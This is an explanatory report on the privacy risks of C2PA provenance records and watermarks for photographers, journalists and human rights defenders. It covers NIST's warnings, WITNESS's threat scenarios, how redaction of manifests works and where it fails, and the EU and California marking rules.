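# Privacy risks of recording provenance and creator information in digital content

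## What a provenance record contains and why NIST saw a privacy risk

Provenance data is recorded information about a digital file's origin and later changes, such as when and where somebody took a photograph and which programs have edited it since. It can also accompany videos, sound recordings and documents. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry-led group, publishes an open standard for signed provenance records, which it calls Content Credentials. C2PA says more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of Content Credentials.

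Provenance records help people judge whether a file is what it appears to be, but the same details can identify the person who made it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drew attention to this conflict in November 2024 in *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (AI 100-4). The report surveys ways of tracing and labelling digital content and has two short sections on privacy.

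Suppose a freelance photographer in a war zone takes a picture of a shelled apartment block with a C2PA-enabled phone, crops it and sends it to a news agency. The technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), works through a simpler case of the same kind. A camera writes a record containing details of the camera, its GPS location, a thumbnail and some hashes that tie the record to the picture. It then signs the record and embeds it in the image file. With the optional parts added, the record for the apartment block could hold all of this:

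| Detail | How it gets there | What a hostile reader could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The phone's clock or an online time-stamping service | When the photographer was there |
| Place | The phone's GPS reading | Where the photographer stood, and perhaps whose balcony it was |
| Device | Camera maker, model or lens | What equipment to look for at a checkpoint |
| Edits | Each C2PA-aware program adds its own entries | What somebody changed, and with which software |
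| Thumbnail | The phone saves a small copy | How the picture looked before the crop |
| Signer | The certificate behind the signature | Which company's device or software made the record |
| Name | An optional identity assertion | Who took the picture |

The news agency has good reasons to want most of that list. So might the army that shelled the building.

### Metadata and watermarks

Metadata is one of two ways provenance data can travel with a file. It is descriptive information that accompanies the content, usually in standard fields inside the same file. Photo formats have long had fields for creation time, location and camera settings. Anyone who copies the file can alter or delete unsigned metadata, and social media platforms often strip it from uploads, partly to protect the people uploading.

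A watermark is information encoded in the content itself, such as in the pixels of an image or the words of a text. An overt watermark, like the logo across a stock photograph, is visible, while a covert one can be found only with a detector. How much a watermark can reveal depends on its capacity. A "zero-bit" watermark can only be detected as present or absent, and its presence might indicate, for example, that a certain AI system made the image. A watermark with more capacity can carry a timestamp, ownership details or a unique ID.

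Covert watermarks matter more for privacy than metadata because they tend to last longer. Designers build them to survive compression and cropping, and they stay in place when a platform strips metadata. NIST reports that researchers have removed most current watermarks, but removal takes some effort or computing power, and the person removing a watermark has to know it is there.

### The parts of a C2PA record

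C2PA calls one signed record a manifest. It has three components: a set of assertions, a claim and a signature.

An assertion is a single statement about the file, such as its location, an edit or a camera model. According to C2PA's FAQ (2025), there are 20 standard assertions, and anyone can define more. Only two are required. One describes actions, such as "created" or "edited", and the other is the "hard binding", which ties the manifest to one exact file. Neither requires a place or a person's name, so a valid record can be sparse. But the claim must also identify the software or device that generated it, so even a sparse record contains some clues.

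The binding works through hashes. A hash is a short value computed from a piece of data, and practically any change to the data produces a different value. The phone writes its assertions, computes a hash of each one and lists those hashes in the claim. It then signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold. If someone later changes the GPS reading, its hash no longer matches the one in the claim. If they also change the hash in the claim, the signature is no longer valid.

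A viewer's software checks the signature with a matching public key. A certificate, issued by a certificate authority, vouches for who holds that key, and C2PA publishes a Trust List of the authorities it accepts. The list is meant for certificates issued to hardware and software, so the signer of the apartment-block picture would normally be a phone maker or an app company and not the photographer. (A certificate used by one phone alone would still let an observer link that phone's pictures to each other.)

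Under the C2PA specification, no one vouches for a GPS reading in a photo's ordinary metadata, even when the hard binding protects it from alteration. Once the phone copies that reading into a separate assertion, the signer vouches for the location. C2PA recommends making such copies where the signer can vouch for the values, and having the hard binding cover the ordinary metadata where possible. A photographer who deletes the GPS field with a general-purpose tool may therefore leave the manifest's copy untouched and also make the picture fail its integrity check.

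When an editor opens the picture in a C2PA-aware program, the program keeps the phone's manifest and adds its own, and the agency's publishing system may add another. Details recorded at capture stay in this chain of manifests unless someone redacts them. The standard permits redaction of most assertions, as long as a record of the removal remains.

Stripping the whole chain from a file may not get rid of it either. A soft binding is a watermark or visual fingerprint that identifies the content even after the file has changed format or size. Software can use it to search a manifest repository, an online store of manifests kept separately from the files they describe, and recover a record that a platform deleted. C2PA presents this as the answer to people who remove provenance data, and it is useful to a publisher fighting forgeries. For our photographer, it means a copy of the record may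 exist on a server that somebody else runs. Soft bindings are optional, so anyone assessing a tool should ask whether it creates them and where the manifests go.

### Why people want detailed records

One of the main reasons to record provenance is to support evidence of abuses. In a hypothetical scenario from C2PA's explainer, a human rights defender films police violence at a protest with a device that records Content Credentials. A human rights organisation checks that the footage contains no AI-generated material and removes the information about the defender. The remaining record improves the chances that a court will admit the footage. The scenario shows why the people most at risk from a detailed record can also benefit most from one.

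Creators also have a more everyday reason to identify themselves: they want credit for their work. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024) gives the example of Charlie, a digital artist whose design goes viral without a name attached. Charlie then decides to link name, social media and copyright information to future work. Audiences want this link too. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes these tools, describes in its *Event Recap* viewers who wonder whether a post really came from the person claiming it.

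Provenance records can also give viewers evidence, beyond an image's appearance, about whether generative AI was used. An editing or generating tool can record in the manifest which actions an AI system performed, and a camera can sign a picture at capture.

A valid signature shows that the signer attached these statements to this file, but NIST points out that the statements may still be wrong. For example, a picture signed by a camera may already have been processed by AI inside the camera. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a summary of a technical study of the C2PA specifications, concludes that nobody should yet rely on them for high-stakes uses, including journalism and legal evidence. If that is right, the risk to the photographer currently outweighs the benefit, because a court might give the record little weight, while someone hunting for the photographer could still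 use its GPS reading.

### Putting a name in the record

Early versions of the C2PA standard listed authorship among the subjects of assertions and allowed the record to include the digital credentials of the individuals involved. Version 2.0, published in January 2024, removed the section on personal credentials, the field for "actors" in the list of edits, and the option to identify humans in the notes attached to assertions. As a result, C2PA's own assertions no longer had fields for explicit personal information such as a photographer's name. Since then, according to C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation*, the core standard has concentrated on "machine" identity, meaning the application, service or device that signs.

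C2PA describes the narrower scope as a way of respecting users' privacy. It is an improvement, but a limited one, because the specification's example of a photograph still includes GPS data. A location can identify a person as surely as a name if only one photographer was there.

C2PA now points to a separate specification for naming people and organisations, the identity assertion of the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG). CAWG approved the first version in September 2024. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, which hosts the group, reported the approval of the newest version, 1.3, in its August bulletin, *DIF Newsletter #64* (2026). Version 1.3 differs from version 1.2 mainly because it drops some fields that no known software used and changes how it reports the results of certificate checks.

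The identity assertion adds a second signature inside the manifest. The person or organisation being named, or a service acting for them, signs a list of hashes that covers the hard binding and any other assertions they want to endorse. The phone or editing program then signs the whole manifest, including the identity assertion. An organisation such as a news publisher can sign with its own certificate, as the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Reading CAWG identity assertions* explains. Individuals can instead use an "identity claims aggregator", which collects confirmations of their identity from other providers and puts them into the assertion on their behalf.

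CAWG calls the resulting link between person and content "non-repudiable". Nobody can move the name to a different picture without detection, and the person named will find it very hard to deny involvement. An artist in a dispute over credit would want such a link, but a photographer under interrogation would not.

CAWG's October 2024 draft describes the danger in its own version of the protest scenario. Jane, a human rights defender, has a camera linked to a digital wallet that records her identity in every file. The organisation that receives her footage decides that publishing her name would be unsafe and redacts it before release. This hides her name from the public but not from anyone who gets the file before the organisation redacts it, such as police who seize her camera.

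### What NIST warned about

NIST treats watermarks and metadata separately. In Section 3.1.1.5, it says that watermarks with room for additional data could leak sensitive information, especially if a tool embeds something about its user without the user's knowledge. NIST singles out covert watermarks because they persist where metadata often disappears, and because users may see no sign of them.

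Section 3.1.2.4, on metadata, begins with the same problem of awareness. People who do not know that a tool is recording metadata may reveal when, where, by whom and with what tool an image was made. NIST warns that, without suitable protections, such leaks could "in extreme cases, enable human rights abuses". The section gives no example of such abuses, so the statement is best read as a warning about what the technology makes possible.

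To protect users, C2PA recommends that tools record metadata only after users have actively opted in, and that users have extensive control over what goes in and what comes out. NIST objects that nobody can enforce a recommendation, so a careless or malicious company could advertise transparency and still expose its users without their consent. C2PA has since opened a conformance programme that checks products against its specification and a set of security requirements. But the specification only "strongly encouraged" developers to give creators control over certain provenance data, so a product could apparently conform without offering much control. A logo or a place on the list of conforming products is therefore weak evidence that a tool is safe for a source in danger.

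NIST raises two further risks. The first is that provenance metadata may pass through many separate systems, and someone could gain access to it in any of them. People also have less control over their data if they cannot delete it from all of these systems, including manifest repositories. The second risk is to the audience. If a file's metadata points to a web address for more information, whoever runs that address can track attempts to open it and so learn who is checking the file.

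The report ends its discussion of metadata with a list of research needs, two of which directly concern privacy. NIST wants more thorough threat modelling, meaning systematic work on who might attack users' privacy and security, and how, when creation and editing tools record metadata. It also wants best practices for balancing the completeness of metadata against other goals, including privacy. NIST noted that the main evaluation of C2PA at the time was a harms-modelling exercise that C2PA had carried out on itself. C2PA listed loss of privacy as a potential harm in that exercise.

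The World Privacy Forum (2024), a US non-profit research group, raised some of these concerns in the public consultation on NIST's draft. It asked NIST for data minimisation and limits on how organisations use the data they hold. It considered opt-in and opt-out choices extremely difficult to implement for metadata, since files move between companies and across borders long after the user has chosen. It also asked NIST to draw on existing standards for digital identity and to have privacy techniques tested before people depend on them. The final text includes a passage on many "windows" for access and exposure that closely follows the Forum's wording. The Forum had also called the draft's omission of biometric data, such as face prints, an oversight, but the final section on metadata privacy still does not mention biometrics.

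## Working out who could be exposed, and how

Before deciding what to leave out of a provenance record, a publisher needs to know who the record could expose, who might be looking for them, and how that person would get the information. For example, a photographer near a front line may fear a soldier who can read the GPS coordinates in the record. Someone who leaks a film of a factory may fear only the factory's owner, who already knows the location and wants the leaker's name.

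WITNESS, a human rights group that helps people document abuses on video, launched *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* in July 2026. The report applies this kind of threat modelling to Content Credentials. WITNESS considers journalists, human rights defenders and documentary filmmakers the people most exposed. The report works through seven scenarios, and about thirty experts reviewed it, according to WITNESS's *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026).

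WITNESS invented the scenarios, so they are not evidence of how often such harm occurs. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026), which quotes the report at length, describes several. In one, a government passes a law against disinformation and then uses provenance data to trace a reporter who exposed its wrongdoing. In another, a local newsroom works through a foreign partner to hide its part in an investigation, but the provenance data reveals its involvement.

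The closest documented cases involve data other than C2PA metadata. WITNESS's *Harms Modelling in the C2PA*, a set of slides, cites the case of the software entrepreneur John McAfee, who was in hiding in 2012 when a magazine published a photo of him whose GPS data placed him in Guatemala. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk* (2026) describes how a Belgian journalist, Nicolas Baudoux, found out where a colleague had been by using a free sample of location data from a US data broker. The sample covered only two weeks of 2025. These cases make two of WITNESS's assumptions plausible, that people publish locations by mistake and that a series of locations can identify someone without a name attached.

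### A name added by default

WITNESS's filmmaker uses C2PA-enabled software because her international distributors require it. During installation, she enters her name, email address and country when asked. By default, the program attaches her account details to every file she exports, using the CAWG identity assertion. She could turn this off, but the option is in an advanced panel she has never opened and is worded for people who know the C2PA specification.

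For most of the year this does her no harm. Then she happens to film a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising without official recognition. She wants to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation abroad, but she exports it without checking the Content Credentials panel, and the exported file contains her name.

As in CAWG's protest scenario, the organisation could redact the filmmaker's name before publishing, but here it would first have to know the name was there. Her best chance to prevent the leak was to export a test file and read its manifest before she sent the clip.

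Real software has some of the features this scenario needs. The Content Authenticity Initiative described an event where an Adobe manager demonstrated a Premiere feature that lets users add identity information to their files. The demonstration is not evidence that Premiere adds names by default, which would be much riskier.

C2PA answers this sort of criticism in its *Due Diligence Actions*, which describes the specifications as opt-in and lists protective features, including redaction and anonymous or pseudonymous signing. C2PA also points out that a record can be valid without sensitive information. Its guidance calls for tools to obtain consent and show creators a preview of what they are about to attach.

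A preview at export would probably have protected the filmmaker, but C2PA labels its implementation guidance "non-normative", meaning that companies don't have to follow it. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a technical review published by the World Privacy Forum in September 2025, found that the choices companies make when they build C2PA into products can override its privacy guidance. C2PA does not require sensitive information, but that does not help a user whose tool adds some anyway.

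The filmmaker's case weakens the argument that provenance is opt-in, because her distributors had made the choice for her. Other creators may face milder pressure to opt in. The World Privacy Forum warns that missing metadata can lower people's trust in a file. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, imagines platforms prioritising files with a verified origin, much as the web came to favour secure connections. If that happens, a photographer who opts out will be safer but may reach fewer people.

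*Privacy Vulnerabilities in C2PA Content Provenance Systems* (2025), a study presented to SMPTE, an engineering society for film and television, examined how news publishers would use C2PA. It found substantial privacy weaknesses in real-world workflows, where exposing a field journalist's identity, location or equipment could put them in physical danger. The person who sets up a newsroom's software may not be the person at risk, so a photographer may never be asked for consent when it is installed.

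### Patterns across many files

Removing the name from each file may not be enough to protect the creator. A manifest might give a place, a time and a device, none of them especially revealing on its own, but someone who collects months of manifests from an activist photographer could map the photographer's movements, even if none of the files is sensitive.

WITNESS's most worrying scenario depends on a smaller clue. A human rights group documents war crimes and takes great care to keep its staff anonymous. Its footage from the conflict zone carries no name, but the manifest still shows which tool signed it. A hostile state identifies the group as follows:

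1. In safer regions, the group signs its work with its own name, using the same tool. Courts and monitoring bodies trust it partly for that reason.
2. This named archive is public, so anyone can learn that the group uses that tool.
3. Other services index C2PA manifests from across the web, which makes the tool's signature searchable.
4. The group submits its anonymous footage to a monitoring body, and the footage enters a semi-public record.
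5. The state matches the signature on the footage to the signature in the archive. It already knows that the group works in the area.

The match would not prove who filmed the footage, because other people could use the same tool. How much it reveals depends on the anonymity set, which is the set of people who could plausibly have produced the record. Suppose 5,000 organisations use the tool worldwide, but only four were in the region that month. If the state had no other information, each of the four would have a one-in-four chance of being the source. But the state also knows about the group's fieldwork, which raises that group's odds above one in four.

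C2PA's replies do little to protect the group, even if the toolmaker follows all the guidance. The group has given no name, so pseudonymous signing doesn't protect it further unless it also makes the group's files look like many other people's. A preview would show the group the tool's name, but the name would seem harmless. The group also can't leave the tool out, because the claim must identify it.

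The group could reduce the risk by using a different, much more popular tool for its dangerous work and never signing named material with it. But the anonymous footage would then lose some of the credibility that the archive provides. One-use certificates could make files harder to link, but only if nothing else in the manifest gives the same clue.

### Server logs from signing and checking

A third source of exposure lies outside the file. When somebody signs a photo, the software may contact one server for a trusted timestamp, another to check a certificate and another to store the manifest. WITNESS warns that each server can keep a record linking a device, its approximate location and a time to a particular piece of content.

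The servers receive different information. A time-stamping service normally receives only a hash, so its operator cannot see the picture. But if the photographer later publishes the file, someone with access to the log may be able to match the hash and find the internet address the request came from. A certificate server receives the identity of the certificate the software is checking, which reveals much more if only one phone uses that certificate than if millions share it. A manifest repository receives the whole record.

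NIST warned that readers can leave traces too, because checking a suspicious picture may send their IP address and the time of the check to a server. In a country where possessing certain footage is dangerous, a log of who checked it would be useful to the police.

Checking whether a certificate has been revoked improves security but can reduce privacy. A certificate authority may need to revoke a certificate if, for instance, a thief copies its private key, and careful software will check for this. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* points out that C2PA makes revocation checks optional for privacy reasons, yet permits only one method, the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). With OCSP, the software asks a server about one certificate. With a revocation list, it downloads details of all the revoked certificates and searches them itself, which reveals much less to the server. The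 paper therefore describes C2PA's choice as the less private of the two.

Readers never opted in to these requests, so calling C2PA opt-in does not answer this criticism. According to WITNESS, the specifications don't require anyone to tell people about the requests, and they contain no consent mechanism or opt-out. Toolmakers can avoid many of the requests, because software can check a signature offline if the manifest is inside the file and the software already holds the list of trusted authorities. Someone who needs to verify dangerous footage is safer using a tool that works this way and disconnecting the device first, though the tool may miss a recent revocation.

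WITNESS describes what the servers could record, not what any particular company records. Readers would need to ask each service how long it keeps logs and whether it would hand them to a government.

### Identity required by law or by a platform

A government could also make creators identify themselves, for example by requiring journalists to register with a national authority before their work can carry verified credentials. WITNESS notes that this would need no change to the C2PA specification, which allows mandatory identity assertions because some organisations have legitimate reasons for them. The software could not distinguish a newspaper's internal rule from one a government imposed for censorship.

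WITNESS thinks the more likely danger in the near term may be a well-meaning regulator that requires C2PA records to fight deepfakes without understanding how much the records can reveal. Governments can also pressure intermediaries. A news agency that signs pictures in its own name keeps the photographer's name out of the file, but Paquin observes that someone could compel the agency to reveal it.

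None of C2PA's replies would protect a journalist from a hostile law. Under such a law, using the standard is no longer optional, including sensitive information becomes necessary, and a preview only shows the journalist what the government has demanded. A toolmaker could refuse to sell its product in that country, but C2PA's guidance cannot make it do so.

### What WITNESS proposes

In the same report, WITNESS also calls provenance technology increasingly necessary, and it has worked on the standard for years. It co-chaired C2PA's Threats and Harms task force, according to its *Potentially systematic provenance and authenticity infrastructure* (2022). Jacobo Castellanos, the lead author of the surveillance report, now co-chairs the task force.

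WITNESS's main proposal, made in comments on a draft of the EU's code of practice, is that AI providers separate two kinds of data. Providers would keep "system" provenance data, which covers tools, models, operations and their sequence. By default, they would protect "personal or contextual" data, which could lead back to an individual, an original file or identifying circumstances. They would include information about users only where strictly necessary or where the user had actively chosen it. They could also remove personal information if the person concerned asked, or if it was not needed for the record.

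WITNESS wants governance as well as technical rules. The surveillance report sets out red lines and governance mechanisms, and Castellanos argues that governance may be the most powerful tool available. WITNESS's *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards*, which draws on its time in C2PA, recommends civil society participation, thorough harm assessments and continued oversight after a standard is finished. *Do We Need a Right to Reality?* (Castellanos and Santos, 2026), by two WITNESS staff members, adds that any new framework must not place extra burdens of proof on the people least able to meet them. For example, a villager with an old phone should not lose credibility because their video has no credentials.

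The proposed split would normally count the human rights group's tool as system data, even though the tool identified the group. WITNESS made the proposal for AI providers, so it would not force the group to sign its camera footage. Still, this case shows that a fixed list of "safe" fields will not work, because whether a field is personal depends on how many other people share its value.

### What the EU and California require

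Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to put machine-readable marks on the audio, images, video and text those systems produce. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover (Garina, 2026, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*).

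These rules do not require the filmmaker to mark her clip, because she filmed it with a camera and did not use generative AI. Article 50 contains no identity requirement, though Techdirt argues that mandatory marking makes later identity requirements close to inevitable. The more immediate risk is that companies will build C2PA into more products to comply, and choose poor defaults.

The accompanying code of practice is voluntary, but signing it gives companies an easier way to show compliance. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must generally add an invisible watermark and record in signed, time-stamped metadata that AI generated the content. They do not have to name the user. They must also offer a tool for detecting their marks, and the tool must not keep the content that people submit. That would protect someone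 checking an AI company's output, but the rule does not cover every C2PA viewer.

The code only partly separates data about the tool from data about the person. PLMJ, a law firm, reports that the code recommends adding further metadata only if it contains no personal or commercial data. But the code lets companies log each piece of content their systems generate, with little guidance on protecting privacy in those logs. If a log includes account names, the company can tell who made a file even when the file doesn't name them.

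Another provision could cause trouble for people who edit real photographs with AI. IPTC's *EU AI Transparency Code of Practice June 2026* (2026), from the body that maintains metadata standards for the news industry, quotes a commitment to keep existing "metadata markings" when an AI system transforms a file. It is unclear whether the commitment would cover a GPS reading in the photo's manifest, and the quoted wording does not include the exception for personal information that WITNESS requested. It is therefore safer for photographers to remove such details before giving a picture to an AI tool.

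WITNESS (2026) argues that the code requires too little provenance. The code makes the fuller history of how someone made and changed a file optional, and WITNESS wants it to be mandatory, with privacy protections. For now, the optional approach has an advantage for people at risk, because a bare "made by AI" mark reveals less than a full history.

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942, amended in 2025 by AB 853) draws the distinction much more clearly. It defines "personal provenance data" to include personal information and any unique device, system or service information that could reasonably be associated with a particular user. "System provenance data" describes the type of tool or the content's authenticity, and must not be reasonably traceable to a particular user. This definition depends on context, so it works better for rare tools than a fixed list would, but it refers to users,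 so it might not protect an organisation.

Large AI providers must offer a free detection tool that shows system data and withholds personal data. The file itself may still contain personal data that other software can read. Providers must also put a unique identifier in their hidden marks, and a company with detailed logs could match that identifier to an account.

AB 853 extends the rules to ordinary photography. From January 2027, large platforms must let users inspect system provenance data and must not knowingly strip it if they can feasibly keep it. For cameras and phones first produced for sale in the state from 2028, makers must give users the option to record the manufacturer, model and time in each picture, and must turn it on by default. These fields are less dangerous than a name or a GPS reading, but an exact time and an unusual camera could be enough to identify the only photographer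 at a small protest.

### How far this meets NIST's request

WITNESS supplies much of the qualitative part of the threat modelling that NIST asked for. It identifies possible victims and attackers, follows information from one system to another, and covers the audience as well as the creator. The SMPTE study examines newsrooms more closely.

Estimates of likelihood are much weaker. C2PA's own harms assessment rates each possible harm, including surveillance through aggregated data, for severity, scale, likelihood, frequency and impact. These ratings are informed judgements. The task force reached them internally, by consulting experts within C2PA and drawing on WITNESS's earlier work, so WITNESS's later agreement with some of them is not independent confirmation.

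Better estimates would require testing actual products. Researchers could set up the main C2PA-enabled cameras and editing programs with their default settings, then record what goes into each file and which servers the software contacts. They could also count how many people use each signing tool in a given region. Until someone publishes such results, a source in danger should assume that an unfamiliar tool records more than it needs to.

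## Leaving information out and redacting it

A photographer and an editor have five ways to keep a dangerous detail out of a published file. The photographer can turn signing off, sign with very few assertions, or encrypt some of them. The editor can redact assertions before publication or strip the whole record. If they act early, fewer copies of the detail exist, but the camera can't later sign something it never recorded.

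### Choices before the photographer sends the file

The photographer of the shelled apartment block is safest attaching no manifest to the photo. With Content Credentials turned off, the phone leaves no certificate or edit history to trace. It may still write its GPS reading into the photo's ordinary metadata, so the photographer has to turn that off separately.

The picture then lacks a signature made at capture, which would be direct evidence that a camera produced it. The news agency can add a manifest when the picture arrives, because C2PA allows manifests for existing files, but that manifest can't reliably show what happened earlier. Even so, a missing record is easier to fix than a leaked one, because nobody can take back a signed GPS reading once others have copied it.

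If the photographer does sign, the signing software can keep the manifest very short by leaving out every optional assertion and the optional parts of the claim. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification makes the software's version number, the operating system and the file's title optional. A sample claim in the specification names "Joe's Photo Editor", version 2.0, on Windows 10, and each such detail shrinks the group of people who could have made the file. A title copied from a file name could reveal more if the photographer named the file after the street.

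The photographer should be strictest about what goes into the claim and the list of actions, because no editor can redact either later. An action can include the time of an edit and a free-text description. A sparse manifest still shows which kind of device signed the picture and that nobody has changed it since, but a court would have to take the photographer's word for where it was taken.

Encrypting information preserves more of the evidence than removing it. C2PA's standard assertions have no encrypted form, so a toolmaker has to define its own encrypted version under its own label. In C2PA's example, a company called Litware encrypts details of the capture device under the label `com.litware.encrypted-metadata`. The signed claim contains a hash of the encrypted data, so a photographer who encrypted a photo's location this way could give a court the key years later and show that the location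 had not changed since the phone signed it.

Ordinary C2PA viewers cannot read the encrypted location, but its label still shows whose tool the photographer used. Anyone who obtains the decryption key can read the location in every copy of the file, so the key should not be on a phone that soldiers might seize. To keep it off the phone, a tool could encrypt the location with a newsroom's public key, so that only the newsroom could decrypt it.

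### Redacting a location step by step

The editor does the redaction, removing an assertion from an earlier manifest and leaving the rest of the chain in place. Content Authenticity Initiative's *Redaction* explains how to do this with an open-source toolkit, and the toolkit's code, in Adobe's *c2pa 0.83.0* (2026), includes a complete example.

The example starts with a test picture whose metadata assertion gives a latitude of 39°21.102′ N and a longitude of 74°26.5737′ W, near Atlantic City in New Jersey. The assertion also names an invented camera, the "Shooter S1". The example is written for programmers, but an editor's software would go through the same steps:

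1. **Find the assertion's address.** The program opens the signed file and reads the address of the metadata assertion. The address includes a label that the phone's software generated when it signed, so the program has to read it from the file.
2. **Create an update manifest.** This type of manifest changes the record without changing the picture. An editor who also wants to crop the picture needs a standard manifest.
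3. **List the address.** The program adds it to the new manifest's list of redactions.
4. **Record a reason.** The program adds a "redacted" action with a reason code, in this case the one for personal information. Other codes cover invalid data, trade secrets and confidential government material.
5. **Sign.** The toolkit fills the old assertion's place with zeros, so that other software can tell a deliberate removal from damage, and signs the new manifest.
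6. **Verify.** The program opens the finished file and confirms that the address is in the list of redactions.

The phone's signature remains valid because redaction does not change the phone's claim. The claim still lists the hash of the missing assertion, and the new manifest records why the assertion is missing.

Step 6 only confirms the redactions that somebody listed, so an editor should also read every remaining assertion. In the example, the search in step 1 stops at the first metadata assertion it finds, but a manifest can contain several, with labels such as `c2pa.metadata` and `c2pa.metadata__1`. A program that copied the example could therefore leave a second location in the file.

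Redaction also works only on whole assertions. In the example, the camera's maker and model disappear along with the coordinates. The Content Authenticity Initiative suggests adding a new assertion with any values worth keeping, but the editor's software signs that one, so the camera's own signature no longer supports them. (Soft redaction, which replaces a hidden value with a proof about it, would preserve more of the evidence.)

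### What an editor may redact

Under version 2.3 of the specification, a manifest cannot redact its own assertions. A phone that has signed a location therefore cannot remove it from that manifest, and a signed file containing the location always exists before any redaction. Nobody may redact the list of actions, which C2PA considers essential to understanding a file's history, or the hard binding, which software needs to check the file's integrity. Later versions may differ, so an editor whose software follows one should check the rules there.

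The removal also stays visible. The new claim must list the address of each redacted assertion, and the address includes the assertion's label, so a reader can see what type of information is gone. For the apartment-block picture, the rules work out like this:

| Detail | Can the agency redact it? | What stays in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Yes | The label and hash of the removed assertion |
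| Name | Yes | The label and hash, which show that the file once named someone |
| Thumbnail | Yes | The label and hash |
| Device | Partly | The claim's description of the software or device that made it |
| Time | Partly | Any time in the list of actions or stored with the signature |
| Edits | No | The whole list |
| Signer | No | The certificate |

The agency can remove even the last two if the photographer's editing program added a manifest after the phone's. The program's manifest contains an "ingredient" assertion that points to the phone's manifest. If the agency redacts that assertion and nothing else refers to the phone's manifest, C2PA requires the agency's software to delete the phone's manifest as well. This removes the phone's certificate and list of actions, but also the evidence that a camera took the picture.

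Redaction can cause validation errors in files that have passed through older software. C2PA has replaced two earlier types of ingredient assertion, and a file that uses either one to refer to a redacted manifest will fail validation. The editor would see the error when checking the finished file, and a reader who saw it might suspect tampering.

C2PA keeps redactions visible so that people and software can evaluate whether a removal was acceptable. This is reasonable for a published location. But if a source's existence is secret, a label showing that the file once named someone may reveal too much, and the editor should remove the entire record.

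### Stripping the whole record

C2PA advises against removing or replacing all of a file's manifests, but accepts that a publisher may want to delete every detail of capture and editing and leave only its own publishing information. Deleting these details is usually the better choice when a source is in serious danger. The publisher can keep the original offline and publish a copy without them under its own signature. Readers then have to trust the publisher's checks, because they can no longer see the camera's signature. C2PA describes a similar arrangement for anonymous sources, in which a journalist verifies the material privately and readers rely on the news organisation.

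Social media platforms often strip metadata from files without being asked. Michael Lampe, a member of OpenAI's technical group, told the World Privacy Forum in 2025 that this was the biggest obstacle to C2PA working as designed, although major platforms were starting to adopt the standard. Cloudflare, a company that delivers images for many websites, discards Content Credentials when a customer's preservation setting is off, so whether a record reaches the public can depend on a setting that the photographer never sees.

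A platform's deletion of provenance records is not reliable protection for a photographer. The platform receives the full record before deleting it, so it could keep a copy or give one to a government. Platforms that delete records today may also stop doing so, and California's law will soon restrict the practice.

### How removed information comes back

Redaction produces a new file and leaves the original unchanged, so unredacted copies may remain on the photographer's phone, in an email or in the agency's archive. To find them, the editor can list everywhere the file went before the redaction and open the copies, which will still show the location. The old manifest can also return by accident if a designer combines a redacted and an unredacted copy in one image. C2PA requires the software to keep both versions of the manifest and relabel one, so the editor would see two nearly identical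 manifests in the combined image.

A manifest repository can also undo a redaction. If somebody stored the phone's manifest there, a stranger could use a soft binding, such as a watermark, to find the unredacted version. C2PA (2024) lists this danger in its harms assessment under the heading "Never forgotten", with the example of human rights defenders and journalists in Afghanistan removing their faces and personal information from the internet.

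The searcher may be able to get the phone's manifest without a watermark. The redacted file still contains that manifest's unique identifier, and C2PA's standard interface for repositories lets software download a manifest by its identifier. Whether the download works depends on who has access to the repository.

A soft-binding assertion or a watermarking action anywhere in the chain is a warning that the unredacted manifest may be recoverable, but a fingerprint search can work without either. The editor can search the likely repositories for the published picture, preferably with software that computes the fingerprint locally, without uploading the image. If the search returns a fuller manifest, the redaction has failed. An empty result proves little, because there is no central repository and some repositories are not publicly searchable. C2PA recommends that repositories let creators delete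 or redact manifests but cannot make them do so, so the dependable protection is never to put the unredacted manifest in a repository.

The same location may remain in the photo's ordinary metadata, where a general-purpose viewer such as ExifTool will show it. Deleting the GPS field after signing can break the hard binding. An editor can avoid this by deleting the field and redacting the assertion in a single export with a standard manifest, which includes a new hard binding. The viewer may also show a field called `dcterms:provenance`, which can hold the web address of a manifest stored elsewhere. If someone strips the manifest from a file but leaves this field, others may still be able to find another copy of the manifest.

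Thumbnails are easy to forget. If the photographer crops out a balcony or blurs a face, the thumbnail in the phone's manifest may still show it. An editor can catch this by comparing the thumbnail in each manifest with the picture about to be published. A thumbnail is also an image file, and C2PA warns that its metadata may contain personal information.

A redaction must also be signed. If a small local group uses its own certificate to remove the photographer's name before sending the picture abroad, it adds its own identity to the record. The group can check for this by redacting a harmless test picture and reading the certificate, software name and signing time in the new manifest. It is generally safer for the agency to sign. A homemade certificate would avoid naming the group but could make an honest redaction look suspicious. The World Privacy Forum reports that, under C2PA's design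 guidance, viewers see a step signed by an untrusted party marked as "invalid".

### Guessing a location from its hash

After a redaction, the hash of the removed assertion remains in the phone's claim. Reversing the hash to recover the location is impractical, but an investigator can guess locations, compute the hash for each and check for a match. This works if there are few enough possible locations.

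The coordinates in the toolkit's example give latitude to a thousandth of a minute and longitude to a ten-thousandth. At that latitude, these steps are about 1.9 m and 0.14 m on the ground. Suppose the investigator knows only that the photographer was within 50 km of a certain town:

- The area is π × (50,000 m)², or about 7.9 billion square metres.
- Each pair of coordinates covers about 0.27 square metres.
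- The circle therefore contains roughly 30 billion possible pairs.
- At a billion guesses a second, the investigator can try them all in about 30 seconds.

One modern graphics card can reach that sort of speed. The investigator must also know everything else in the assertion exactly, which is harder. In the example, the rest is only the camera's maker and model, which the claim may well reveal. A real assertion could also contain the time. If the investigator knew the date but not the time of day, there would be 86,400 possible seconds to try for each place, and the search would take 30 days on one card or about 43 minutes on a thousand.

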